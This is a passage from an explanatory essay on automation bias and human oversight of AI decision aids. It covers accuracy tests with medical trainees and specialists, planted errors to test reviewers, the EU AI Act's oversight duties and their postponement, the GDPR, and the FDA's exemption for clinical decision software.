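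The trainees still get 22% of cases wrong with the AI, so they also need a second reviewer. This could be a specialist, who would ideally judge each case before seeing the trainee's answer or the AI's. The AI alone would get only 10% wrong, so a hospital with few specialists might consider letting it decide some cases by itself, as in the chest X-ray calculation.

An average across the groups would have hidden the difference between them, and it would have depended on how many of each took part. If the test included equal numbers of trainees and specialists, the average gain would be 6.9 points, and the hospital might give the AI to everyone. But if specialists read 95% of the hospital's scans, its overall accuracy would then fall by about 0.4 points.

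The hospital could easily detect the trainees' gain, but not the specialists' small loss. Estimating that loss to within one percentage point would take around 5,000 judgments with the AI and 5,000 without, or somewhat fewer if the same people judged the same cases with and without it. If a smaller test finds no significant effect on specialists, the hospital still won't know whether the AI helps or harms them. It should also count missed diagnoses and false alarms separately, because a small loss of overall accuracy could be acceptable if it came with fewer missed cancers.

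The results may not last, because a new version of the AI makes different mistakes and users may check it less as they get used to it. The hospital should therefore repeat the test from time to time. It could also occasionally plant errors in ordinary work and reveal each one as soon as the user has decided, before it affects a patient. The spacecraft experiment suggests that these planted errors might also keep people checking, though its students used the aid for only one session.

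### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override the output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the amendment as the first substantive change to the Act. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

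*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. The original Act included medical devices among those products.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, protects people from decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. It therefore matters whether a human reviewer makes the decision or just approves the AI's.

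In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

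This exemption assumes that professionals who can review the reasons will do so, and will notice when the reasons are wrong. The mammography study casts doubt on this, since radiologists rarely opened the chart of reasons and were no better at resisting errors when they had it.

### Whether a trained reviewer is enough

Both the EU and the American rules rely on a competent person to catch the AI's mistakes. The best evidence that this can work comes from people who could do the task well alone and had the time and information to check. They include the aneurysm specialists in Munich and the students on the simulated spacecraft who had seen the aid fail.

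Other trained people did much worse. Experienced British screeners overlooked cancers they had found without AI, doctors who had taken a course on AI still made more errors when its advice was flawed, and training in verification did not reduce airline pilots' errors. Motivation isn't a full remedy either, since paying online participants for accuracy recovered only part of what they lost by using AI.

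The evidence supports relying on reviewers who have shown that they can catch this particular AI's errors under normal working conditions, rather than on anyone who has completed a training course. Vicente and Matute note that current legislation doesn't define what skills overseers need or what counts as adequate supervision. An organization might try to meet its duties with a short course on automation bias, although making people aware of the problem has had mixed results at best. A regulator could instead ask how well each user group catches errors planted deliberately in the AI's output.

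When an AI system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Requiring separate checks is sensible, because the students who worked in pairs on Skitka's flight task caught no more errors than those who worked alone. But if both reviewers see the AI's match before they compare the faces themselves, they may both defer to it.
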